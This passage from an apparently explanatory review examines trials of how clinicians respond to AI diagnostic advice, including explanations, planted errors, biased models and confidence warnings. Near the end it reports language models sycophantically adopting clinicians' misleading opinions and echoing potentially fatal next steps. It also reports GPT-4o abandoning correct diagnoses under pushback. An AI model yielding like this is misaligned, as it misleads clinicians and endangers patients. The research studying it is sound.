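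The clinicians wanted short, optional explanations that show trends in vital signs instead of familiar facts such as length of stay. Six wanted to see how certain the system was or whether its predictions might be biased. In *An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians*, Jung and colleagues (2026) tried a similar design for ventilator advice with four doctors and four nurses in Germany. The first level of the display showed the advice, its certainty and a warning if any measurement was highly unusual. The second level listed the available data, the most important inputs and simple rules that approximated the model's calculation.

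Both groups liked the first level. The doctors also found the second useful, but the nurses thought it too detailed. Nurses often adjust the ventilator themselves, so the person about to make a change might never see a warning on the second level. The study tested an early mock-up without a working model behind it, and measured only what eight people thought of the design.

### Telling AI plans from colleagues' plans

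*Evaluating AI-based comprehensive clinical decision support for sepsis and ARDS* (Gazola, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan for a much larger study, called a Clinician Turing Test. It concerns the AI ventilator assistant (AVA), a system for patients on ventilators who have both sepsis and acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), a severe form of lung failure. The team aims to recruit 350 intensive care clinicians from six American hospitals and show each one nine vignettes based on real patients. Each vignette comes with a treatment plan, and participants have to guess whether it is AVA's or the one the patient's clinicians carried out. The two are equally likely. The team expected results in 2026.

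If participants cannot tell AVA's plans from human ones, the team would take this as a strong early sign that AVA's advice is safe and appropriate. The test poses no risk to patients and would expose a system whose plans are often bizarre, but it is much less able to detect rare errors. Suppose 5% of AVA's plans could seriously harm a patient, and participants recognized all of these as AI but had to guess about every other plan. They would be right about 52.5% of the AI plans and 50% of the human ones, or 51.25% overall, which is very close to the result of guessing every time.

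Like the AI Clinician's shadow-mode study, the test uses ordinary practice as the standard for a system meant to improve on it. The participants will also rate how safe and appropriate each plan is. Those ratings would be more informative about AVA than the guesses, especially if the team reports the worst-rated plans individually and has independent experts review them.

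## Explanations attached to wrong advice: experiments with clinicians

An explanation could protect patients if it lets a clinician see why advice is wrong. Suppose a model diagnoses pneumonia from a chest X-ray. If its explanation highlights a pale patch in the lung, the doctor can look at the patch, but if it highlights the collarbone, the doctor has a reason to ignore the diagnosis.

The Imperial simulation could not test this idea, because its explanations were the same for safe and unsafe advice. Other researchers have compared how clinicians respond to wrong advice with and without an explanation.

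### The legal condition of independent review

American law relies on a similar idea. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision support software from regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings. It must work with medical information, and it must use that information to support a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. It must also be intended to let the professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that he or she is not meant to rely primarily on any of them when diagnosing or treating a patient.

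*Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued on 29 January, describes how developers can meet this last condition. It recommends that they explain in plain language how they built and tested the software, what data they used and what inputs the software needs. For each patient, the software should show relevant information and flag problems such as missing or unexpected values. The recommendations are not binding, and developers can meet the condition in other ways.

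FDA says software for critical, time-sensitive decisions does not meet the condition, because the user is unlikely to have time to review anything. It adds that urgency increases automation bias, which it says includes failing to act because no prompt appeared. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the agency still has not said when a decision counts as time-critical.

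Much intensive care software would probably remain a regulated device under these rules, however good its explanations were. Advice on the next hour's vasopressor dose is urgent, and a model that reads chest X-rays fails the first condition. For software that meets the conditions, the guidance is mainly about what information developers should supply. Some of this software may need usability testing, but under the guidance developers do not have to show that clinicians who review the basis of a wrong recommendation notice the error.

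### Heat maps that pointed to the bones

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each saw nine vignettes of patients with acute respiratory failure, which included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. They judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was to be the cause.

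The vignettes included two without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a biased one. The researchers tied each bias to an irrelevant feature. The biased models rated pneumonia as likely in patients aged 80 or over, heart failure in patients with a body mass index of 30 or more, and COPD when the X-ray was blurred. The researchers randomly assigned 226 of the clinicians to also see heat maps of the X-ray areas that had influenced the model, while the other 231 saw only its predictions.

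| Condition | Accuracy | Change from baseline in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% (68.3 to 77.8) | Baseline |
| Standard model | About 76% | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Standard model with heat maps | About 77% | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | About 62% | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model with heat maps | About 64% | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased models, clinicians who saw heat maps were 2.3 points more accurate than those who did not (−2.7 to 7.2). The heat maps may therefore have recovered more than half of the lost accuracy or lowered accuracy slightly further, but they probably did not recover all of it.

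This was a favourable test for the hypothesis, because the heat maps contained the clue clinicians needed. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the maps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. But a heat map shows only which parts of the image the model used. A clinician who sees colour over a rib has to work out that the model was using the bone and not the lung behind it, and that the prediction is therefore worthless. Most hospital clinicians have little practice at this.

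The results also imply a limit on how much bias a hospital could tolerate. Without heat maps, the harm from biased predictions would cancel out the benefit of standard ones if about one prediction in five were biased (0.8 × 2.9 ≈ 0.2 × 11.3). With heat maps, the limit would be about one in three. These estimates are rough because the intervals are wide, but a model can do more harm than good even if most of its predictions are right.

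### Wrong suggestions without explanations

Automation bias can be strong even when advice comes without an explanation. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists used the standard scale to rate how suspicious mammograms looked. Each mammogram was shown with a rating supposedly from an AI system. The first ten AI ratings were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

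| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. These figures compare mammograms with right and wrong suggestions, not readers with and without AI, so harder images could explain some of the gap. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, accordingly places the evidence of such harm among smaller or non-randomized studies. Still, case difficulty is unlikely to explain all of a fall from 80% to 20%.

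### Three outcomes inside one accuracy figure

Studies of AI advice often report only clinicians' overall accuracy. That figure combines how often they accept correct advice with how often they reject wrong advice, and an explanation can improve one while worsening the other.

In a hypothetical example, a system advises clinicians on 100 patients and is right about 90. The clinicians reach the right answer when they accept correct advice or reject wrong advice, and make a mistake otherwise.

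| | Advice alone | Advice with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 72 of 90 (80%) | 81 of 90 (90%) |
| Wrong advice rejected | 6 of 10 (60%) | 3 of 10 (30%) |
| Overall accuracy | 78% | 84% |

The explanation raises accuracy by six points because it makes the advice more persuasive and most of the advice is right. However, clinicians follow seven of the ten wrong recommendations, up from four without the explanation. A hospital that saw only the bottom row might wrongly conclude that explanations help clinicians catch errors.

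Doctors can also make mistakes by rejecting correct advice. Sánchez describes a randomized trial in which doctors scored 76% on diagnostic cases with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. An explanation that helped those doctors accept more of the model's correct answers would have been useful, even if it didn't help them spot the wrong ones.

### Step-by-step reasoning for radiologists

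*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of presenting GPT-4's advice to 101 American radiologists. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and one or more scans. One group worked without AI. The other groups received a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short justification for each, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

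The table counts a radiologist who gave the same diagnosis as the model (or the first diagnosis on the model's list) as following the advice. The ranges cover both correct and incorrect explanations.

| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Change in radiologists' accuracy, in points (95% interval) | Followed a correct diagnosis | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | +5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 81–90% | 25–31% |
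| Ranked list | 65% for the first diagnosis | +2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 91–94% | 30% |

Radiologists who saw the model's reasoning were the most accurate, 7.2 points above those who saw a single diagnosis (0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helps doctors identify and correct the model's errors. The last column supports this only in comparison with the ranked list, because radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw a diagnosis with hardly any explanation.

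The advantage over the single diagnosis must have had other causes. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed correct diagnoses somewhat more often, and they received better advice, because GPT-4 got one more of the 20 cases right when it reasoned step by step. If radiologists solve such a case 90% of the time with correct advice and 30% of the time with wrong advice, that one case would account for 3 points of the 7.2-point advantage.

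The team checked for this with a regression that adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct, and reasoning still had an advantage over the single diagnosis. In a second analysis, limited to cases where the advice was equally good or bad in every format, reasoning no longer had a significant effect, but that analysis left out many of the cases in which AI made the most difference.

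Errors in the explanation did not make radiologists less likely to give the correct diagnosis either. When the reasoning contained an error but led to the correct diagnosis, 94% gave that diagnosis, compared with 91% when the reasoning was sound. They may have spotted the error and judged the diagnosis on other grounds, or they may have paid little attention to the reasoning. The study did not record what they thought before they saw the advice, so it cannot show how many would have given the same diagnosis anyway.

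GPT-4 alone was also more accurate than any group of radiologists. On these cases, almost anything that made radiologists follow its advice more often would have raised their accuracy, whether or not they could tell good advice from bad.

### Reasoning shown after a misleading list

In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) did record doctors' first opinions. At a hospital in Chengdu, 28 physicians each diagnosed five patients with rare blood diseases. For each patient, they gave one diagnosis from the admission record, a second after seeing ten diagnoses suggested by OpenAI's o1, and a third after reading its reasoning.

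The AI's help significantly improved the accuracy of less experienced physicians, but not that of specialists. When the model had failed to produce the correct diagnosis, which Yu and colleagues called a biased output, physicians often did no better than before or did worse, and the written reasoning did not reduce this effect.

No improvement is expected when the right answer is missing, so only the declines are evidence of harm. But missing answers are common in this field. In an earlier phase of the study, the preview version of o1 left the correct diagnosis out of its top ten for about 30% of 158 patients. Its reasoning would not help in such a case, because it is about the diagnoses the model considered. A doctor would have to notice that none of them fitted the patient well.

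The physicians all saw the list of suggestions before the reasoning, which limits what the study can show about the reasoning's effect. A comparison group that saw the list and then had extra time to think, instead of seeing the reasoning, would separate the effect of the reasoning from that of a second look.

### Skin images: lay people and family doctors

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested explanations on two groups in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, which *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026. In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training each classified 12 skin images as melanoma or a harmless mole. An AI model gave the right answer for ten images and the wrong answer for two.

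Participants saw the prediction alone or with one of three explanations: a heat map, a set of similar images, or a paragraph written by GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can read images. The table shows how much the AI changed their accuracy, in percentage points.

| Display | AI right | AI wrong | All 12 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
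| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Every type of explanation increased both the benefit of correct predictions and the harm of wrong ones, and written explanations increased both the most. Written explanations had the best overall results only because five-sixths of the predictions were correct. If half had been wrong, written explanations would have lowered accuracy by 3.9 points, compared with 3.0 points for predictions shown without an explanation.

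GPT-4V wrote a justification for whichever diagnosis another model had predicted, melanoma or mole. In one case, the other model misclassified an unusual mole as melanoma, and GPT-4V's explanation cited the mole's asymmetry. Unusual moles can be asymmetrical too, so a reader could confirm the observation and still accept the wrong diagnosis. Xu and colleagues found that the explanations rarely included invented features but often relied on ambiguous ones. They also note that their instructions to GPT-4V may have encouraged a confident tone.

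In the second, harder experiment, 153 primary care physicians had to name the disease in each image from hundreds of possibilities. Without AI, their first choice was right 11.5% of the time. AI advice, which was right for about 79% of images, raised this by 21.5 percentage points on average. The gain was 25.8 points with the prediction alone and 17.7 with written explanations, but this difference was not statistically significant.

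Wrong predictions had almost no measurable effect on the physicians' accuracy. Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians were resilient, and MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* also reports that incorrect AI assistance did not mislead clinicians. This reading is generous, because a physician who is right 11.5% of the time has little accuracy to lose, and one who replaces a wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis counts as unaffected. The number of physicians who adopted the AI's wrong answer would be a better measure.

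The physicians also made limited use of correct advice. After they saw the AI's answer, their first choice was right for about 33% of images, so it must have been wrong for more than half of the images that the AI got right, though many physicians listed the correct disease second or third. They may have resisted wrong advice partly because they were slow to adopt any advice, rather than because they could tell which advice was wrong.

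A comparison with 320 medical students is better evidence that expertise matters. The students did the same task and relied on the AI more than the physicians did. Written explanations also made physicians' confidence match their accuracy more closely, even when the AI was wrong. This could help in practice if doctors who feel unsure order another test or ask a colleague.

Whether clinicians see the AI's answer before giving their own may also matter. Half of the participants gave their own answer first, and the others saw the AI's answer first. Among physicians who received written explanations, the share who were right only when the AI was right was 19 percentage points higher in the group that saw the AI's answer first. With about 19 physicians in each group, that is a difference of three or four people. Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see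 the AI's, but Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which early suggestions improved accuracy and late ones had little effect. Both could be right, because early advice may make doctors more likely to accept both good and bad suggestions.

### Better explanations or evidence to check

The explanations in these experiments may have been poor, and better ones might work. The University of Michigan quotes Jabbour as saying that clinicians have to understand what an explanation is communicating, and they had to work out most of what the heat maps meant for themselves. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* tested explanations designed to resemble a dermatologist's own reasoning. The average accuracy of 76 dermatologists was 79.9% with the AI's predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations as well. Accuracy rose for 34 of them, fell for 20 and stayed the same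 for 22.

This is reasonable evidence that an explanation's design matters. But the gain combines cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong, so it could come from doctors accepting correct predictions more often, as in the invented example. An explanation that is clearer and closer to how doctors think may also make wrong advice more convincing.

Developers could make this worse by treating acceptance as the goal. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, adding an explanation did not significantly increase how closely doctors followed the AI's advice. The paper suggests that one reason may be that the explanation was too basic to persuade them. Some participants found the inputs listed in the explanation physiologically implausible. If the advice was wrong, their doubt was useful, and a more persuasive explanation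 might have removed it.

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, reject post hoc explanations on principle. They argue that an explanation that perfectly matched a complex model would be that model, so any simpler account is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. They want experts to test systems' outputs against established knowledge and real outcomes instead. But an incomplete explanation can still reveal an important fault, as Jabbour and colleagues' heat maps did. The clinicians' difficulty was recognizing what the heat maps revealed. Clinicians also still need to check a system's advice about each patient, even if it has been tested in advance, because a system that is right 95% of the time will still be wrong about some patients.

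A display could instead give clinicians evidence they can check without understanding the model. For a diagnosis of pneumonia, it might show the patient's temperature, the relevant part of the X-ray and the latest cultures, with links to the record, and list any missing results. The FDA's advice to show missing and unexpected values fits this approach. A clinician who sees negative cultures and no fever has a reason to doubt the diagnosis.

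Some evidence supports giving information without a recommendation. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 other people decided whether to send medical help or the police to a mental health crisis. When a biased AI recommended what to do, both groups chose the police more often for African American and Muslim men. When the same bias appeared only as a flag describing a risk, their decisions stayed as unbiased as without AI. However, the flag was not evidence that anyone could check, so the experiment shows the benefit of leaving out the recommendation more than that of adding facts.

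The skin study also shows a risk of this approach. Similar images are checkable evidence, since anyone can compare them with the patient's skin. Yet wrong predictions reduced lay people's accuracy more when similar images accompanied them than when they appeared alone. The system chose only images with the same label as its prediction, so a wrong diagnosis of melanoma came with several real melanomas that looked similar. Showing the most similar images regardless of diagnosis would have let users see when a mole matched equally well.

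Evidence chosen to support an answer can therefore mislead doctors just as an argument for it can. Listing alternatives is not enough either, since radiologists who saw five ranked diagnoses were the most likely to follow a wrong first choice. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list may look complete and so discourage doctors from considering other diagnoses. A more useful display would show the evidence against the leading diagnosis, although staff may not have time to read it in an emergency.

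None of these experiments directly compared an explanation with balanced evidence. A trial could show clinicians the same right and wrong advice alone, with an explanation, with supporting evidence, or with evidence for and against it. It should record each clinician's diagnosis before and after the advice, and report separately how often clinicians accepted correct advice and rejected wrong advice. Balanced evidence would be the better choice if it led clinicians to reject more wrong advice without rejecting more correct advice.

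## Warning doctors that an answer may be wrong: the Lahore trials

Clinicians given an explanation must still work out whether the advice is wrong. Software could instead warn them by marking a particular answer as doubtful. A team based mainly at Lahore University of Management Sciences in Pakistan first measured how much a language model's errors lowered trained doctors' diagnostic scores, and then tested a warning.

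### Errors planted in GPT-4o's advice

The first trial ran from June to August 2025 and is reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, which has since appeared in a journal. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult advice from GPT-4o or ignore it. Half received the model's advice unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the six vignettes. Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which advice each doctor had received.

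| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These figures are averages over all six cases, although the advice differed in only three. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the planted errors lowered scores by about 28 points per affected case. About 70% of participants in each group consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The errors could have misled only those who consulted it, so their scores may have fallen by around 40 points per affected case.

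Not all of this loss is automation bias, because the trial compared bad advice with good advice and had no group without AI. Suppose doctors working alone would score 70% on such a case, good advice raises this to 85%, and bad advice lowers it to 57%. Of the 28-point gap, 15 points come from good advice helping the first group and 13 from errors harming the second. The trial can't show how much of the real loss comes from each. It also had no untrained doctors, so the training may have reduced the loss even though it did not prevent it.

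### A benchmark score and a traffic light

The second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), recruited 72 AI-trained doctors. This time all the doctors could consult the same advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained planted errors for three of the six vignettes. Half of them also saw two cues when they opened the advice: ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical test sets, and a rating of the advice for that case, which was shown as a percentage and a coloured light.

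The percentage was the average confidence of three language models. According to the trial's registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, these were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. The light was red if the percentage was below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, green if it was 100%, and orange in between.

Doctors who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who did not (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The difference probably reflects better diagnoses more than fuller answers, because the scoring rules gave up to 18 points for the leading diagnosis and at most one for each supporting finding or next step (reproduced from the registry in Syfrah, 2026).

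The 7.6 points cannot be compared with the 14 lost in the first trial to show that the warning undid half the damage. The trials used different versions of ChatGPT, and nobody in the second trial received error-free advice, so we don't know how much the planted errors lowered accuracy there.

Qazi and colleagues' abstract gives only a combined score for all six cases, not separate scores for correct and wrong advice. If the whole gain came from the three cases with errors, it was about 15 points on each. The average would be almost the same if scores rose by 20 points on those cases and fell by 5 on the others because doctors had begun to doubt good advice. If only 5% of a hospital's advice were wrong, the cues would raise the average score by 0.8 points in the first situation and lower it by 3.8 in the second (0.05 × 20 − 0.95 × 5).

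### Which cue helped

The trial also can't separate the effects of the two cues, because doctors saw either both or neither. The benchmark figure was the same for every case, so it could only make doctors more or less cautious in general, while the light could direct their attention to particular answers. A hospital would want to know which cue mattered, since showing the benchmark figure takes almost no resources and the light requires three more models to assess every answer.

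The light may well have caused most of the effect. Recent models score highly on medical benchmarks, but the advice in the trial was wrong in half of the cases, so a high benchmark figure alone would have encouraged too much trust. However, any coloured warning might make people slow down, even an inaccurate one. A larger trial could give some doctors the figure alone, some the light alone, and some a light whose colour was random.

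### Rare errors and errors that models share

Half of the advice in the trial was wrong, so a flag was more likely to be right than it would be if errors were rarer. A flag that was right 89% of the time when it appeared under those conditions would be right only about 30% of the time if 5% of answers were wrong. Doctors might start ignoring the red lights after weeks of false alarms, but a single session of about 75 minutes was too short to test this.

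The rating also works only if the three models don't share the error. In this invented example, ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy is 90%, so an average below 90% turns the light red.

| Advice | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5.1 | Average | Light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, and all three models doubt it | 20% | 35% | 50% | 35% | Red |
| Wrong, and one model doubts it | 50% | 96% | 97% | 81% | Red |
| Wrong, and all three models share the error | 97% | 98% | 99% | 98% | Orange |
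| Correct | 97% | 98% | 99% | 98% | Orange |

One low rating can be enough to trigger a warning. If two models rate the advice at 98%, any rating below 74% from the third brings the average under 90%. But the last two rows look the same to the doctor. Green would probably be rare, because it requires a rating of 100% from every model. Orange would therefore cover both nearly certain answers and mistakes the models share.

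The planted errors probably made the models' task easier than it would be in practice. The researchers wrote the errors, so GPT-5.1 was rating mistakes it had not made. In a hospital it would rate its own answers, including wrong ones it would give every time it was asked. Tests of agreement between models have found that different models sometimes make the same mistake. The raters also read the advice before judging it, which could bias them towards it. Asking each model for its own diagnosis first and then comparing the answers would be a more independent check.

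### Suggestions during a consultation

The Lahore doctors read finished cases. In practice, a doctor forms a diagnosis while talking to the patient, and advice can arrive before the doctor has asked all the questions. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) tested such advice on 13 family doctors from Madrid. The doctors held 260 spoken consultations with patients simulated by GPT-4o. In 140 of them, an AI assistant followed the conversation and displayed possible diagnoses and further questions to ask. In the other 120, the assistant generated suggestions but did not show them to the doctor.

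Doctors included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it, a difference of 12.3 percentage points (2.7 to 22.6).

The hidden suggestions provide a comparison that the first Lahore trial lacked. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong and visible, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). When it was wrong and hidden, they matched in 19 of 47 (40%), so doctors evidently reached many of the same wrong diagnoses on their own. At the 40% rate, about 21 of the 29 matches would have happened without the display, which leaves about 8 that it may have caused. That estimate is uncertain, because the adjusted difference of 17 percentage points has an interval from −2.7 to 36.8.

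The assistant appeared to raise accuracy by 44 points in the hardest quarter of cases and lower it by 8 in the easiest. These figures are less informative than they look because the researchers defined a case's difficulty by how often unassisted doctors in the same study got it wrong, and each case had only three unassisted consultations on average. If all three doctors happened to get a case right, it counted as easy and the assisted doctors could not do better. One of the study's listed affiliations is Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

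### Two opinions and a synthesis

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested a customized version of GPT-4 that analysed each vignette separately from the doctor. It then produced a table showing where the two agreed and differed, with comments for and against each diagnosis. Seventy American clinicians took part, nearly all in internal medicine. Some saw the AI's analysis before writing their own, and the others wrote theirs first and could then revise it.

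| Condition | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctor with conventional resources | 75% |
| Doctor first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then doctor | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Doctors did significantly better with either arrangement than with conventional resources. The two arrangements did not differ significantly overall, but doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps (1.1 to 16). This result does not undermine the advice to commit to a diagnosis first, because the AI alone scored higher than unaided doctors and the researchers planted no errors.

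Among doctors who answered before consulting the AI, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after the consultation and fell in 12. Everett and colleagues argue that hospitals need to know how often such declines occur and how severe they are before deciding to use a tool like this.

It is unclear how much the synthesis itself helped, because no group received the AI's analysis without it. Ordinary access to GPT-4 had barely helped doctors in the earlier trial that Sánchez described, which used the same vignettes. Everett and colleagues credit their design for the improvement. Experience with generative AI may also have contributed, since 32% of the earlier participants had never used it, compared with 8% in the new trial. The 75% baseline came from the first answers of doctors who later revised them, so a second look may explain some of their improvement.

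Letting doctors answer first had another drawback. They pasted their answers into the system along with the case, and the AI tended to repeat them despite instructions to ignore them. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's supposedly independent list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor went first, and 3% of the time when the AI went first.

### When the doctor's opinion steers the model

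A larger study, *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026), tested this effect without live doctors. It used 61 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and 21 configurations of eight models. Each configuration analysed every case 20 times without an opinion, 20 times with an expert's opinion that included the correct diagnosis, and 20 times with a misleading opinion that omitted the diagnosis and proposed next steps that could harm the patient.

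With the expert's opinion, all 21 configurations listed the correct diagnosis more often, by 20.4 percentage points on average. Some of this gain must come from copying, because the answer was in the text. With the misleading opinion, the average rate of correct diagnoses fell by 5.4 points, and the decline was statistically significant for 14 configurations. The rate for GPT-4o, the model behind the advice in the first Lahore trial, fell by 29.8 points, while the rate for Gemini 3 Pro hardly changed.

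The researchers also argued with the models, for the correct diagnosis when a model was wrong and for a plausible wrong one when it was right. GPT-4o switched 100% of the time when it was wrong and 97% when it was right. A doctor who persuaded GPT-4o to agree would therefore have learned almost nothing about whose diagnosis was correct. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5 switched 26% of the time when it was wrong and 6% when it was right. GPT-5's agreement was more informative, but the model also rejected most valid corrections.

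One remedy was to add a statement that the doctor was not confident. In the three models tested this way, this offset the loss of correct diagnoses caused by misleading opinions and kept the benefit of expert opinions. It was less reliable against the most dangerous suggestions. GPT-5 repeated 41% of the potentially fatal next steps without any added instruction, and 37% to 52% with the three forms of instruction the team tried.

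Doctors could not steer the model's advice in the second Lahore trial, because the researchers had generated it beforehand. In ordinary use, a doctor might mention a suspected diagnosis when asking for advice. The answer could then lean towards that diagnosis, and so could the rating if the other models received the same message. Hospitals could avoid much of this problem by having the model analyse the case before it receives the doctor's opinion.

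### No comparable results from intensive care

All of these studies used vignettes or simulated patients, and none took place in intensive care. *Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care* (2026), a systematic review of randomized trials, calls the clinical impact of such systems in the ICU uncertain because most research develops models instead of testing them prospectively.

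A registered trial, *Point-of-Care AI Assistance and Critical Care Outcomes*, would test a language model with real patients. Its investigators plan to randomize 1,000 people admitted to medical intensive care, according to MedPath's record. Both groups would receive usual care, and ChatGPT-5 would also analyse the admission records of one group. The main outcome is a combined count of medical errors. The trial was due to start in January 2026, but the registry still listed it as not yet recruiting on 19 May.

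A smaller pilot of ChatGPT in a medical intensive care unit was due to finish in May 2026. It enrolled 15 participants and used questionnaires to measure outcomes such as satisfaction, workload and confidence, according to Tundra Space's *Evaluation of the Feasibility and Effectiveness of Generative AI-Assisted Multidisciplinary Decision Support*. Neither trial's registered design includes a warning that a particular answer may be wrong. The larger trial's investigators could test such a warning by adding a third group whose doctors also saw a rating of each answer.
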